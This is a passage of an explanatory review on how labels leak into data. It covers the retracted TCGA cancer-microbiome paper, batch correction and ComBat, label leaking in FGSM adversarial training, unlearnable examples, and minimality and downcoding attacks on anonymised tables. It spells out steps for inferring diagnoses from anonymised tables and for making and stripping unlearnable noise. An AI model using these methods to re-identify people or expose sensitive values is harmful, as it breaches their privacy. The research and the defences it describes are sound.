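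The differences between normalised zeros were often tiny. Poore's team had argued that a gap of 0.006 in the Hepandensovirus values was not significant. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer replied that the models do not need large gaps. The models combined many decision trees, and a decision tree can exploit a tiny difference, as one did with the bank customers' data.

To test the effect on whole models, Gihawi and colleagues selected 12,803 tumours and 66 genera for which every raw count was zero. No model can use such data to tell cancers apart. They then substituted the normalised values and ran Poore's code. Across 32 cancer types, the median sensitivity (the share of cases found) was 0.94 and the median specificity (the share of other samples correctly excluded) was 0.90. For 14 types, the model's AUROC was at least as high as the original model's.

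They concluded that all of this signal came from the normalisation. Austin and Korem (2025) dispute this inference in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*. Their counterexample is the centred log-ratio, which replaces zeros with a small number, divides each count by the geometric mean of the sample's counts, and takes the logarithm. A zero then gets a lower value in a sample with many other microbes than in a sample with few. If tumours contain more microbes than normal tissue, the transformed zeros will differ between them, even though the transformation uses no labels and so cannot leak any.

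This is a valid objection to treating informative zeros as proof of leakage. Voom can also make zeros informative, since the value it gives a zero depends on the sample's total reads. But SNM also uses the sample's origin, and Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer showed that the normalised zeros for Hepandensovirus varied with the sequencing centre. Even if some of the signal came from total reads, it could not be evidence of a virus absent from the samples.

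Gihawi and colleagues could not identify the exact step that went wrong. In a comment on the website Retraction Watch, Aaron Thomason reported that Poore's code had marked 58 genera, including Hepandensovirus, for removal before Voom, but that they remained in the strictly filtered data. Thomason suspects that these genera distorted Voom's estimates.

### Human DNA counted as bacterial

A separate flaw affected the raw counts before normalisation. Poore and colleagues started with reads that had not matched older versions of the human genome, then compared them with a database of 59,974 microbial genomes that did not include the human genome. Gihawi and colleagues found that, on average, 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample remained in the three cancer types they checked. Many of these reads matched bacterial genomes in the database because some draft bacterial genomes contain mislabelled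 stretches of human DNA.

In bladder cancer samples, the average number of Streptococcus reads fell from about 560,000 to 36 when the reads were filtered with a newer human genome and matched against a database containing complete bacterial genomes and the human genome. In the original data, 98.5% of the bladder cancer read counts of ten or more were at least ten times too high.

This error could make a genus appear in samples where it was absent, but it cannot explain the Hepandensovirus result, because the raw counts there were zero. Even a perfect normalisation would have left the false bacterial counts in place.

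### The authors' reply

In *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024) defended the original conclusions. To test the normalisation, they trained separate models for each of seven sequencing centres, using either raw or normalised data. The models trained on raw and normalised data had equivalent AUROCs and relied on similar genera.

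This shows that models could distinguish cancers within a centre without any normalisation. But all samples from a centre receive the same adjustment for that centre, so a trace that separates centres cannot help a model distinguish cancers within one. The comparison therefore cannot show whether such traces helped the original models, which used samples from every centre.

Raw data from one centre can also reflect the hospital that supplied the tissue. If hospitals differ in both their contaminants and the mix of cancers they treat, a model can identify the cancer from the contamination. The blog post examined this for bladder cancer and head and neck cancer samples sequenced at Harvard. After the author removed microbial signals found in normal tissue and adjusted for hospital, no visible difference between the cancers remained. This result is not conclusive either, because adjusting for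 hospital can remove a real difference between cancers that come from different hospitals.

Sepich-Poore and colleagues acknowledge that cancer types were unevenly spread across centres and hospitals, and that correcting for centre and hospital could in theory have introduced information about cancer type. They consider the practical effect minimal because of the comparison within centres. They also found that their models' accuracy fell when they scrambled the labels or shuffled the counts. But shuffling values that have already been normalised would destroy any information the normalisation had introduced, along with any real signal, so testing the normalisation requires shuffling the data before normalising it.

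The team found human sequences in only about 1% of the genomes in its database, and attributed most of the fall in microbial read counts to the newer human genome that Gihawi and colleagues had used as a filter. The two groups disagree about why human reads were classed as microbial, but not about whether the original counts were too high. In the team's later work, the share of TCGA reads classed as microbial fell from 2.5% to 0.08%.

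Their strongest evidence is a new analysis, limited to 689 species, that removed human reads much more strictly. Models distinguished 24 cancer types with an average AUROC of 0.95 for tumours and 0.92 for blood. However, the batch correction for these models could adjust only for sequencing centre, not also for hospital.

### Retractions and later reanalyses

*Nature* retracted the 2020 paper on June 26, 2024, after other papers had cited it 610 times. The notice, which Retraction Watch reproduces, states that expert review had confirmed that some findings were affected and that "the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported". It does not say which flaw was decisive. All the authors agreed to the retraction.

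More than a dozen other studies had used the same data. Hermida and colleagues, for example, used the normalised values to predict how long patients would survive, and the journal that published their work retracted it too. The values already contained information about the diagnosis when researchers downloaded them, so any study that used them had the same problem.

Later evidence is mixed. According to ecancer's *In extensive sequencing study scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome*, researchers at Johns Hopkins found far less microbial DNA in the same tissue samples than earlier studies had reported, and no association between microbes and many cancer types. The researchers included Steven Salzberg, who had led the 2023 reanalysis.

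*Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* (2026) compares the Johns Hopkins data with the data from Sepich-Poore and colleagues. For 19 or 20 of 24 cancer types, depending on the starting dataset, a cancer's microbial profile was significantly closer to the same cancer's profile in the other dataset than to those of other cancers. The study treats this as evidence that the signatures are biological. The agreement makes an artefact of one team's processing less likely, but both teams analysed TCGA samples, so contamination from the hospitals could also explain it. A 2026 review, *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, says the wider question of microbial signatures in samples with very little microbial DNA is unresolved.

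### Overconfidence after batch correction

Statisticians had warned about this kind of correction before the cancer study. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, analysed the same basic model, in which the analyst estimates group and batch effects together and subtracts only the batch effects. A corrected value is then

Y′ = α + β + (γ − γ̂) + error

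The term in brackets is the error in the estimated batch effect. It is the same for every sample in a batch, so the correction replaces the batch effect with a new, usually smaller one. If the groups are spread evenly across batches, the error affects them equally. Otherwise it shifts one group relative to the other, and an analyst who treats the corrected data as free of batch effects will underestimate the uncertainty.

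For groups A and B, with n_A and n_B samples in total and n_iA and n_iB in batch i, the real precision of the comparison depends on an effective sample size

ν = Σᵢ 1/(1/n_iA + 1/n_iB)

An analysis that ignores the batches instead assumes

ν₀ = 1/(1/n_A + 1/n_B)

Suppose one batch has one sample from group A and five from group B, and another has the reverse. Then ν is 1.67 and ν₀ is 3, so the analysis overstates the effective sample size by a factor of 1.8. The factor is still 1.8 with 100 times as many samples in the same proportions. In large samples, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% would have a real rate of about 14%, and one with a nominal rate of 0.1% would have a real rate of about 1.4%. The distortion is worst for the small p-values that researchers rely on when they test thousands of genes.

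Nygaard and colleagues reanalysed an experiment comparing a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version. The treatments were spread very unevenly across the batches. When they first corrected the data for batch effects while preserving differences between treatments, they found 2,011 genes that seemed to respond differently to the two drugs. They found 11 when they instead included batch in the statistical model.

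Their result concerns comparisons of group averages, where a false difference in one gene may be small. A predictive model can combine such differences across hundreds of features, as in the example of a shift estimated from noise. They advise spreading the groups evenly across batches, or else accounting for batch in the final analysis. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation* calls the second approach a one-step method because it creates no separate corrected dataset.

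### ComBat harmonisation

The tool that Nygaard and colleagues used for the first of those analyses was ComBat, which researchers also use to combine brain scans from different scanners. It corrects each site's spread as well as its average. In simplified form, if γ is a site's shift, δ its relative spread and Z the diagnosis to preserve, then

X′ = α + βZ + (X − α − βZ − γ)/δ

which rearranges to

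X′ = (X − γ)/δ + (1 − 1/δ)(α + βZ)

Unless δ is 1, the corrected value depends directly on the patient's diagnosis. Suppose that patients with an illness average 10 units higher on some measurement, that the usual standard deviation is 10, and that one scanner's is 12.5, so δ is 1.25. If two people have the same raw measurement from that scanner but only one is ill, their corrected values differ by 2 units. The correction widens the gap between ill and healthy people from 0.8 to 1 standard deviation. If the values follow bell curves, this raises the AUROC from about 0.71 to 0.76, even though the scanner is no better at detecting the illness.

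*Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024) shows that when diagnoses are unevenly distributed across sites, target leakage drives the improvements in prediction from ComBat. A clinic could not reproduce those improvements because it does not yet know a new patient's diagnosis.

The study proposes PrettYharmonize, a method that harmonises the data under different pretended diagnoses. It bases its prediction on the subtle differences between the resulting versions, so it never needs the true diagnosis of the patient being tested. On benchmark data, brain scans and clinical records, it performed about as well as the methods that leak the diagnosis.

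## Adversarial training examples that give away the class

The corrections described so far were meant to make data cleaner or safer to share. Adversarial training alters data to make it harder to classify, but it can use each record's label in the same way. An adversarial example is an input, usually a photograph, that someone has changed in a barely noticeable way so that a neural network misclassifies it. In adversarial training, developers generate these examples throughout training and teach the network to classify them correctly. Z is again the image's class.

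### The fast gradient sign method

A quick way to make an adversarial example is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

X′ = X + ε · sign(∇ₓL(X, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel value in an image by a fixed amount, ε, in the direction that raises the network's loss. The gradient of the loss gives that direction for each value. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, with ε = 8, a pixel value of 100 becomes 92 or 108. The loss compares the network's prediction with the image's true class, so the changes FGSM makes depend on that class.

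Logistic regression shows how an adversarial example can reveal its class. Suppose a model with weights w gives an image probability p of being in class 1 rather than class 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is (p − y)w, where y is the image's true class. Because p lies between 0 and 1, p − y is negative for images in class 1 and positive for those in class 0. FGSM therefore subtracts ε · sign(w) from every image in class 1 and adds it to every image in class 0. This is a fixed shift for each group, like the 0.7 points in the test scores. In a deep network the gradient also varies from image to image, so the shift is less uniform, but it still depends on the class.

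The logistic regression cannot exploit this shift itself, because the shift always lowers its score for the correct class. For any network and a small enough ε,

L(X′, y) ≈ L(X, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(X, y)‖₁

where the last term adds up the absolute values of the gradient and so cannot be negative. A network can do better on the altered image than on the original only if its loss first rises along the step and then falls again. Adversarial training can produce such a curve, because it adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the end of the step.

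### Label leaking on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, discovered the problem when they applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained Inception v3, an image classifier, on batches of 32 images, replacing half of each batch with adversarial versions computed from the network's current weights. They chose the perturbation size, ε, at random for each image, up to 16, because a network trained with one fixed value became robust only to that value.

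They compared FGSM with a one-step method that doesn't use the true class. This second method finds the class to which the network gives the lowest probability for the image, then moves each pixel value by ε in the direction that raises that probability. The table shows how often each network's top prediction was correct on 50,000 validation images altered with the method used in its training.

| Method | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
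|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |
| FGSM with the true class | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |

At ε = 8, an attack designed to cause mistakes cut the network's error rate from 23.4% to 11.3%. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. They say an image's label has leaked if the network correctly classifies the adversarial version made with the true label but misclassifies one made without it.

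Other one-step methods that used the true label also leaked, though less. The leak disappeared when the method did not use the true label or when it took many small steps. The researchers then re-examined an older classifier of handwritten digits and found that it had leaked 79 labels in a test set of 10,000. Nobody had noticed, because the attack caused far more errors than the leak prevented.

### Replacing the true label

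Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing the true label in FGSM with the network's predicted class when testing robustness. The prediction is usually right, but it comes from the image alone, so it adds no information about the true class.

Adversarial examples made with predicted labels worked poorly for training. In a separate comparison, networks faced FGSM attacks that used the true label, with ε = 2. A network trained on examples made with predicted labels was right 43.2% of the time, hardly better than the 40.7% of a network with no adversarial training. Accuracy rose to 72.9% when the training examples used the least likely class and 73.0% when they used a randomly chosen class. The researchers therefore recommended one of these two for training.

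Higher accuracy on altered images does not prove that the true label has leaked into them. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect even when the attack did not use true labels. It attributes the effect to the curve described above, where moving an image along its original gradient can end up lowering the loss after one-step training. A change made without the true label can still make existing information easier to use, so removing the label does not rule out misleadingly good test results.

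### Why one step is easier to recognise than many

FGSM calculates one gradient and moves every pixel value by the full ε. The basic iterative method moves each value by 1 at a time, recalculates the gradient after each step, and keeps the total change within ε. With ε = 8, it takes ten steps. Kurakin and colleagues, who tested this method, suggested that its examples are more varied and less predictable, which makes their construction harder for a network to learn.

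Recalculating the gradient also lets the attack change direction. If the network has learned to recognise the pattern from the first few steps, the loss starts to fall, and the next gradient points away from that pattern. FGSM doesn't recalculate the gradient, so it takes the full step in its original direction even if that makes the image easier to classify.

The feedback may matter more than the variety of the perturbations. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM perturbations within a class were less alike than those from projected gradient descent (PGD), a widely used iterative attack, yet the network's predictions for FGSM images were more uniform. A network can evidently detect a common signal in perturbations that differ considerably by ordinary measures of similarity.

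### How one-step training fails

In the 2016 experiments, adversarial training with one-step examples gave little protection against iterated attacks. At ε = 16, an iterated version of the least-likely-class attack reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for a network with ordinary training. Iterated attacks later became the standard for training and testing. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) credits Madry and colleagues with finding that label leaking does not occur when training uses projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterated attack.

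But iterated attacks are slow, so researchers went back to one-step training and tried to make it reliable. According to *SORA* (2026), Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that starting FGSM from a randomly altered image can prevent a failure called catastrophic overfitting. When this happens, accuracy against iterated attacks drops to zero within a few epochs, while accuracy against FGSM rises quickly.

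Zhengbao He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, showed that a network in this state predicts the label from the perturbation. After the collapse, their network correctly classified 75.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images, 99.3% of FGSM images and 0.1% of PGD images. They then gave each image a random label and used that label to compute the FGSM perturbation. A normal network would predict the random label less than 10% of the time. A collapsed network trained with ε = 16 did so more than 90% of the time, so its predictions depended largely on the perturbation rather than the picture. One trained with ε = 8 did so only about 40% of the time.

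This test is better evidence of a leak than high accuracy alone, because the picture contains no information about a random label. The researchers also traced the behaviour to a small part of the network. Removing one of the 64 channels in the first layer cut accuracy on FGSM images from 99.3% to 13.0% but barely changed accuracy on clean ones. They found that taking several steps is not enough to prevent the collapse if the steps are large.

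Later methods try to remove the class signal during training. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* reports that label information from certain images can transfer to others, and uses those images to find and remove it. Zhao and colleagues penalised the network when the perturbations for a class resembled their running average. With ε = 16, this raised final accuracy against a PGD attack from zero to 34% but lowered accuracy against FGSM from 77% to 44%. The lower FGSM figure is probably a more accurate measure of robustness, since the network could no longer rely on the shared pattern.

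Researchers have not settled on one cause of catastrophic overfitting. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, triggered it by adding image features that helped identify the class but were not enough for robust classification. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to drift in the network's weights.

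### Data made unlearnable on purpose

The leak in adversarial training was accidental, but other researchers deliberately add a class signal to images to stop people from training on them without permission. Someone who posts photographs online, for example, may not want a company to use them for face recognition. A network trained on the altered images, called "unlearnable examples", should do well on them but fail on ordinary images, because it has learned the added signal instead of what the pictures show.

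In the simplest version, every image in a class gets the same faint pattern:

X′ = X + δ_y

Like Oracle LEACE, this method adds a fixed vector to every record in a group, but its vectors are meant to make the classes easier to tell apart. Other versions compute a different perturbation for each image. One common type, error-minimising noise, does the reverse of FGSM by lowering the loss on the true class, so that the network has little left to learn from the picture.

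In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021), Yu, Zhang and colleagues looked for what several such methods have in common. They trained linear models to identify the class of each CIFAR-10 image from its perturbation alone. The models fitted 91.5% to 100% of the perturbations correctly, depending on the method, compared with 49.9% of the clean images. The perturbations were therefore almost linearly separable, so weighted sums of their pixel values were nearly enough to sort them by class.

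To check that separability was enough to do the damage, they made artificial noise without using any pictures:

1. Choose a different corner of a high-dimensional cube for each class.
2. Scatter random points around each corner, one for each image in the class.
3. Turn each point into a coarse pattern of square patches, so that cropping or flipping the image does not destroy the signal.
4. Scale the pattern down until it is barely visible and add it to an image of that class.

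Generating this noise took less than three seconds, compared with about an hour for error-minimising noise. A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images classified 94.69% of clean test images correctly. One trained on images with the artificial noise classified 13.54% of them correctly, when guessing would give 10%.

The protection covers only the altered images. When Yu and colleagues altered half of the training set, the network still reached 92.9% accuracy, almost the same as the 92.4% it reached with the clean half alone, so the altered half contributed very little.

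### Exceptions to the linear explanation

Linearly separable perturbations are sufficient, but not necessary, to stop a network from learning to classify clean images. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) tested perturbations in which each pixel value depends on its neighbours. A linear model fitted only 39.58% of these perturbations, compared with 53.88% of clean images, yet networks trained on the altered images still failed on clean ones.

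Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* that linear models trained on unlearnable data still classify more than 30% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while deep networks can fall to 10%. One might expect linear models to suffer at least as much if a linear shortcut were the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues measured the mutual information between a network's internal features for clean images and its features for altered ones. Across the methods they compared, larger drops in mutual information tended to accompany larger drops in accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.78. They then designed perturbations to reduce mutual information, which lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 9.95%. The correlation does not establish that lower mutual information causes the loss of accuracy, but the new method's success gives that idea some support.

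### Ways around the protection

A simple signal is also easy to detect and remove. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) proposes checking whether a simple network fits a dataset suspiciously well. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues removed class-wise patterns by training a linear classifier on the altered images and projecting out the directions it used. Networks could then learn from the resulting images.

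The networks had often learned useful features even before this step. The researchers kept a poisoned network's internal features and retrained only its last layer, using 5,000 clean images. For one type of perturbation, accuracy reached 69.99%, compared with 35.97% for a network with random features. For class-wise error-minimising noise, accuracy reached only 34.09%, so the damage extended to the internal features.

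Adversarial training can also defeat the protection. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, it raised accuracy from 10.05% to 86.89% on data with class-wise perturbations. For perturbations that differed from image to image, adding random noise was enough to raise it from 13.58% to 94.22%.

Most of these studies trained networks from scratch, but developers often start with a network already trained on other images. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained in this way. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 84% after fine-tuning on clean data, 62% after fine-tuning on data with error-minimising noise, and 54% with linearly separable noise of the kind Yu and colleagues devised. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) offers an explanation for networks whose early layers stay fixed during fine-tuning: those layers respond mainly to the broad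 shapes in natural images and filter out much of the finer-grained perturbation.

Li and colleagues also developed a stronger perturbation. They simulated a pretrained network learning the correct classes, then adjusted each class's pattern until it made the network assign images from other classes to that class. This reduced the pretrained network's accuracy to 14%.

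## Anonymised tables whose grouping reveals the sensitive value

The corrections described so far change the measurements or images. Publishers of medical and census tables often reduce the level of detail instead, for example by replacing a date of birth with a year. Here Z is a sensitive value such as a diagnosis, and the publisher releases the diagnoses but wants to hide whose they are. If the choice of which records to make less detailed depends on Z, the published table can reveal a person's diagnosis.

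### k-anonymity and l-diversity

Even in a table without names, a reader may recognise someone from a combination of ordinary facts, such as date of birth, postcode and sex. Statisticians call such facts quasi-identifiers. According to *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022), 44% of people in the 2010 US census had a unique combination of census block, age and sex.

A table is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others. Publishers usually achieve this by making the quasi-identifiers coarser. *Minimality Attack in Privacy Preserving Data Publishing* (Wong, Fu and colleagues, 2007) uses an example to show why this may not protect a diagnosis. The next table, adapted from that example, describes seven patients of the same sex and postcode.

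| Patients | Month of birth | Diagnosis | Month as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andre and Kim | November 1930 | HIV (both) | November or December 1930 |
| Five others | December 1930 | Nothing sensitive | November or December 1930 |

With exact months, this table is already 2-anonymous, since the smaller group has two members. But anyone who knows that Andre was born in November 1930 can see that Andre has HIV, because everyone in that group does.

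A stricter condition, l-diversity, is meant to prevent this. In the simplified form that Wong and colleagues use, no sensitive value may account for more than 1/l of any group. For l = 2, the November group fails, so the publisher merges the two months. Two of the seven patients in the merged group have HIV, which seems to put the probability that Andre has it at 29%, well below the promised limit of 50%.

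### The minimality attack

Coarser data is less useful, so algorithms that enforce l-diversity usually coarsen a group only when they must. If only one of the two November patients had had HIV, the table would have been 2-diverse and the algorithm would have kept the exact months. The merger therefore depends on the diagnoses, and a reader who understands the algorithm can use it to infer them.

Suppose the reader knows everyone's month of birth from a public register. There are 21 ways to assign two HIV diagnoses to seven patients. In ten, both cases are in December, and in another ten, each month has one case. Neither arrangement breaks 2-diversity, so neither would have caused a merger, and the only remaining possibility is that Andre and Kim both have HIV.

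Wong and colleagues call this a minimality attack. Another of their examples leaves some uncertainty. A publisher who has promised 2-diversity releases a merged group of 14 people, five of whom have HIV. The reader knows that it combines two pairs of people and a group of ten. The group of ten cannot have caused the merger, because even five cases would be only half of it. At least one of the pairs must therefore consist of two people with HIV, which leaves 430 of the 2,002 possible assignments:

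| Cases in pair 1 | Cases in pair 2 | Cases in the group of ten | Possible assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 120 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 90 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 90 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 120 |

If these are equally likely, the probability that a given member of pair 1 has HIV is

(220 × 1 + 90 × ½)/430 = 0.616

The published group suggests 5/14, or 0.36, and the promised limit was 0.5.

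The attacker needs to know the target's quasi-identifiers, the values that occur in the original table, and the privacy requirement, but does not need a register of names. Some publishing methods release the list of values anyway, and the attacker can often infer l from the published table.

The promise can still hold when some assignments of diagnoses to people are ruled out. Suppose a merged group combines four people with two others, and three of the six have a sensitive diagnosis. Someone who knows the algorithm can rule out 12 of the 20 possible assignments, but each person's probability of having the diagnosis is still exactly one half.

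Coarsening the merged group further does not help, because the reader can still work out why the merger was needed. Enforcing a stricter standard than necessary can also fail. *Anonymization-Based Attacks in Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing* (Wong et al., 2009) describes a publisher who wants to keep every probability below one half and enforces 3-diversity. A group of three people contains two HIV cases, so the algorithm merges it with a group of six that has none. If both cases had been in the group of six, or one in each group, the groups would already have satisfied 3-diversity. The reader can therefore infer that both cases are among the three people, so each of them has a 2/3 probability of having HIV.

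### A test on real records and a proposed remedy

Wong and colleagues tried the attack on 45,222 records from Adult, a standard demographic dataset. They treated schooling that ended before ninth grade as the sensitive value, which applied to 1,566 people. With l = 2, the attacker assigned the sensitive value to the exposed records with an average probability of about 0.9. The share of sensitive records exposed grew with l and with the number of quasi-identifiers. The calculation took under four minutes on an ordinary computer of the time.

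One exposed record belonged to a self-employed 80-year-old who had left school in seventh or eighth grade. The algorithm had merged it with the record of a high-school graduate of the same age and marital status who worked in the private sector. Only the self-employed person's schooling could have made the merger necessary.

The experiment set no minimum group size beyond what l-diversity required. A publisher who also enforced 5-anonymity would have had to merge that record regardless of the person's schooling, so the merge would have revealed less.

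As a remedy, Wong and colleagues propose a standard called m-confidentiality. It requires that no attacker who knows the privacy requirement and the minimality principle can link a person to a sensitive value with a probability above 1/m. Their algorithm, MASK, aims to meet this standard with m = l:

1. Make the table k-anonymous without looking at the sensitive values.
2. Find the groups that violate l-diversity. For each one, also select l − 1 groups that satisfy it, choosing those with the highest shares of sensitive values.
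3. Record the shares of sensitive values in the selected groups.
4. For each violating group, pick one of these shares at random and change people's sensitive values until the group matches it.

Because the first step ignores the sensitive values, a merger no longer reveals them. The last step does use them, but the altered groups resemble the selected ones, and only one in l of these groups has been altered. The drawback is that some published diagnoses are false. In the experiments, MASK sometimes coarsened the quasi-identifiers less than an ordinary l-diversity algorithm did.

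Wong and colleagues argue that MASK is m-confidential because it does not follow the minimality principle. Departing from that principle blocks the attack described above, but their argument does not prove that MASK is safe from every attacker who knows how it works.

### How much an attacker can gain

In *Minimizing minimality and maximizing utility*, Cormode, Li and colleagues (2010) argue that careful design can almost entirely prevent the attack. They show that many algorithms are immune, and that the attacker's belief rises by at most a small constant for algorithms with a certain symmetry. Even for an algorithm they chose because it was vulnerable, the attacker's belief rises by at most a small constant factor. In their experiments, the attacker's confidence about any individual stayed low.

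Cohen describes one of the defences they recommend, which is to form groups using only the quasi-identifiers. The grouping then depends only on information the attacker may already have, so it reveals nothing new about the diagnoses.

A later patent, *Generating Minimality-Attack-Resistant Data* (Cormode, Li and Srivastava, 2014), describes two procedures that do check the sensitive values. Both first sort the records by quasi-identifiers. Bucket merging cuts the sorted list into buckets of l records and adds buckets to a group until the group is l-diverse. Halving starts with the whole table and splits it in two. It keeps the split only if both halves are l-diverse, then does the same to each half.

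A small calculation suggests that halving is much safer than bucket merging, although the patent presents both as resistant to minimality attacks. Suppose l is 2, only HIV counts as sensitive, and a published group has four patients, two of them with HIV. Under bucket merging, the first two patients in the sorted list would have formed their own group unless both had HIV, so a reader who knows the order can identify both cases with certainty. Under halving, the group stayed whole because both cases were in the same half, but the reader cannot tell which half, so the probability for each patient remains 50%.

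For larger values of l, the same argument applies to a group made of two buckets. The group must contain exactly two cases, both in the first bucket, so each person in that bucket has a 2/l probability of being a case, twice the promised limit. If l is 20, the probability is 10% instead of 5%. Doubling may be tolerable when l is large, but when l is 2, it raises the probability from 50% to 100%.

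*Transparent Anonymization* (2010) measures the risk from an attacker who knows everything about the anonymisation process except the sensitive values, and identifies three algorithms that keep this risk within the promised limit.

### Downcoding

Defenders of these methods can take the more cautious option of treating every column as a quasi-identifier. The publisher then no longer has to guess which facts an attacker might know, and l-diversity reduces to k-anonymity. But Cohen showed that minimality can still reveal the details that the coarsening was meant to hide.

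In one of Cohen's examples, a table records whether each of four people is old and whether each is rich. Two are neither old nor rich. The other two are old, but only one of them is rich. To make the table 2-anonymous, the algorithm hides whether the two old people are rich and leaves the rest unchanged. If both or neither had been rich, their records would already have matched, and the algorithm would have hidden nothing. A reader can therefore conclude that exactly one of them is rich.

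Cohen calls this downcoding because it reverses some of the coarsening. The attacks apply to algorithms that are hierarchical and minimal. A hierarchical algorithm coarsens values along a fixed scheme, such as city, country and continent. A minimal one never coarsens a record when a more detailed version would still be k-anonymous.

The main theorem concerns tables in which the number of attributes grows faster than the logarithm of the number of records, N. For every k ≥ 2, some data distribution and hierarchy make every minimal hierarchical algorithm vulnerable. An attacker can correctly narrow down the values of at least three eighths of the attributes in each of a fixed fraction of the records. The probability that the attack fails shrinks faster than any inverse power of N.

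The proof uses clustered data. In Cohen's illustration, k is 10, and 100 records are spread over ten clusters. Most records lie very close to their cluster's centre in every attribute, but about one in ten is widely scattered. The hierarchy allows three descriptions of a value in a cluster: within 6.6 of the centre, farther out, or anywhere in the cluster.

Suppose a cluster contains exactly ten records, one of them scattered, and all ten must look alike after anonymisation. The nine close records are always within 6.6 of the centre, so the algorithm needs the vaguest description only for attributes in which the scattered record lies farther out than that. The pattern of coarsening therefore shows, for each attribute, whether the scattered record is near the centre.

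In a second theorem, the attacker recovers every attribute of every record with a probability as close to 1 as desired, but the data is more contrived. Both theorems show only that k-anonymity can fail for some data. Cohen argues that the clustered data is plausible, since an analyst might well build a hierarchy around clusters of about k records. But Cohen did not test downcoding on real data or on existing anonymisation software, and knew of no free package that guarantees minimality.

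### Identifying students in a published dataset

Cohen's demonstration on real data exploited a different weakness. Harvard and MIT had published records of 476,532 students who took online courses on the EdX platform. To comply with US student privacy law, experts had made the data 5-anonymous separately for each of 17 overlapping sets of quasi-identifiers, such as a student's country, sex, year of birth and activity in one course.

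When Cohen combined the 17 sets, 33,925 students (7.1%) were unique. Many records lacked a year of birth or another personal detail, so some of these students could not be told apart with confidence. Counting a missing detail as a possible match for any value left 9,125 unique students.

Cohen then considered an employer who knows which certificates a job applicant earned, along with the applicant's sex, year of birth, location and education. These details would single out 732 students, of whom 333 had failed to complete at least one course. Cohen searched LinkedIn for matches to 135 students whose records were especially distinctive and identified three, with an estimated confidence of 90 to 95%. All three had dropped out of a course, which their profiles did not mention.

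This undermined a common defence of k-anonymity, which was that earlier attacks had succeeded only because the data was not anonymised properly. When Cohen reported the problem, Harvard and MIT promptly replaced the dataset with a heavily redacted one. More recently, *(ℓ,δ)-Diversity* (Rameshwar and Tandon, 2025) analyses how the protection weakens when an attacker combines several anonymised datasets that include the same person.

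### When refusing to answer reveals the answer

Some data holders answer statistical questions, such as the average or highest salary in a group, instead of publishing a table. A program called an auditor refuses any question whose answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal an individual's value. Shmatikov's lecture *Query Auditing* explains that a refusal can itself disclose information.

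Suppose an auditor refuses to answer any query that would reveal one person's salary. Someone asks for the highest salary among Ana, Ben and Carla, and the auditor answers 90,000. The person then asks for the highest salary among Ana and Ben. If it is also 90,000, the auditor can safely say so, since Carla could earn any amount up to that. If it is lower, answering would reveal that Carla earns 90,000, so the auditor refuses. But the auditor refuses only in that case, so the refusal reveals Carla's salary anyway.

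In 2005, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a remedy they called simulatable auditing. The auditor decides whether to refuse a new question without looking at its true answer, using only the questions asked and the answers already given. In the example, it would refuse regardless of the true answer, because some possible answers would expose Carla.

The person asking could have predicted this refusal, because the decision depends only on information they already have. Again by the data processing inequality, the refusal adds no information. But the auditor also refuses questions whose true answers would have been harmless.

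*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* instead presents a method that calculates everything each refusal discloses and uses this, along with the earlier answers, to judge the next question.

### Differential privacy

Both k-anonymity and l-diversity are conditions on the published table. As *Lowering the cost of anonymization* points out, an algorithm can always satisfy such a condition and still leak private data through the way it chooses its output. Differential privacy is instead a condition on the algorithm. An algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set S of possible outputs,

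P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The algorithm that merged the months of birth fails this test for every ε. It would not have merged them if Kim did not have HIV, so changing that one diagnosis changes the probability of a merger from 1 to 0.

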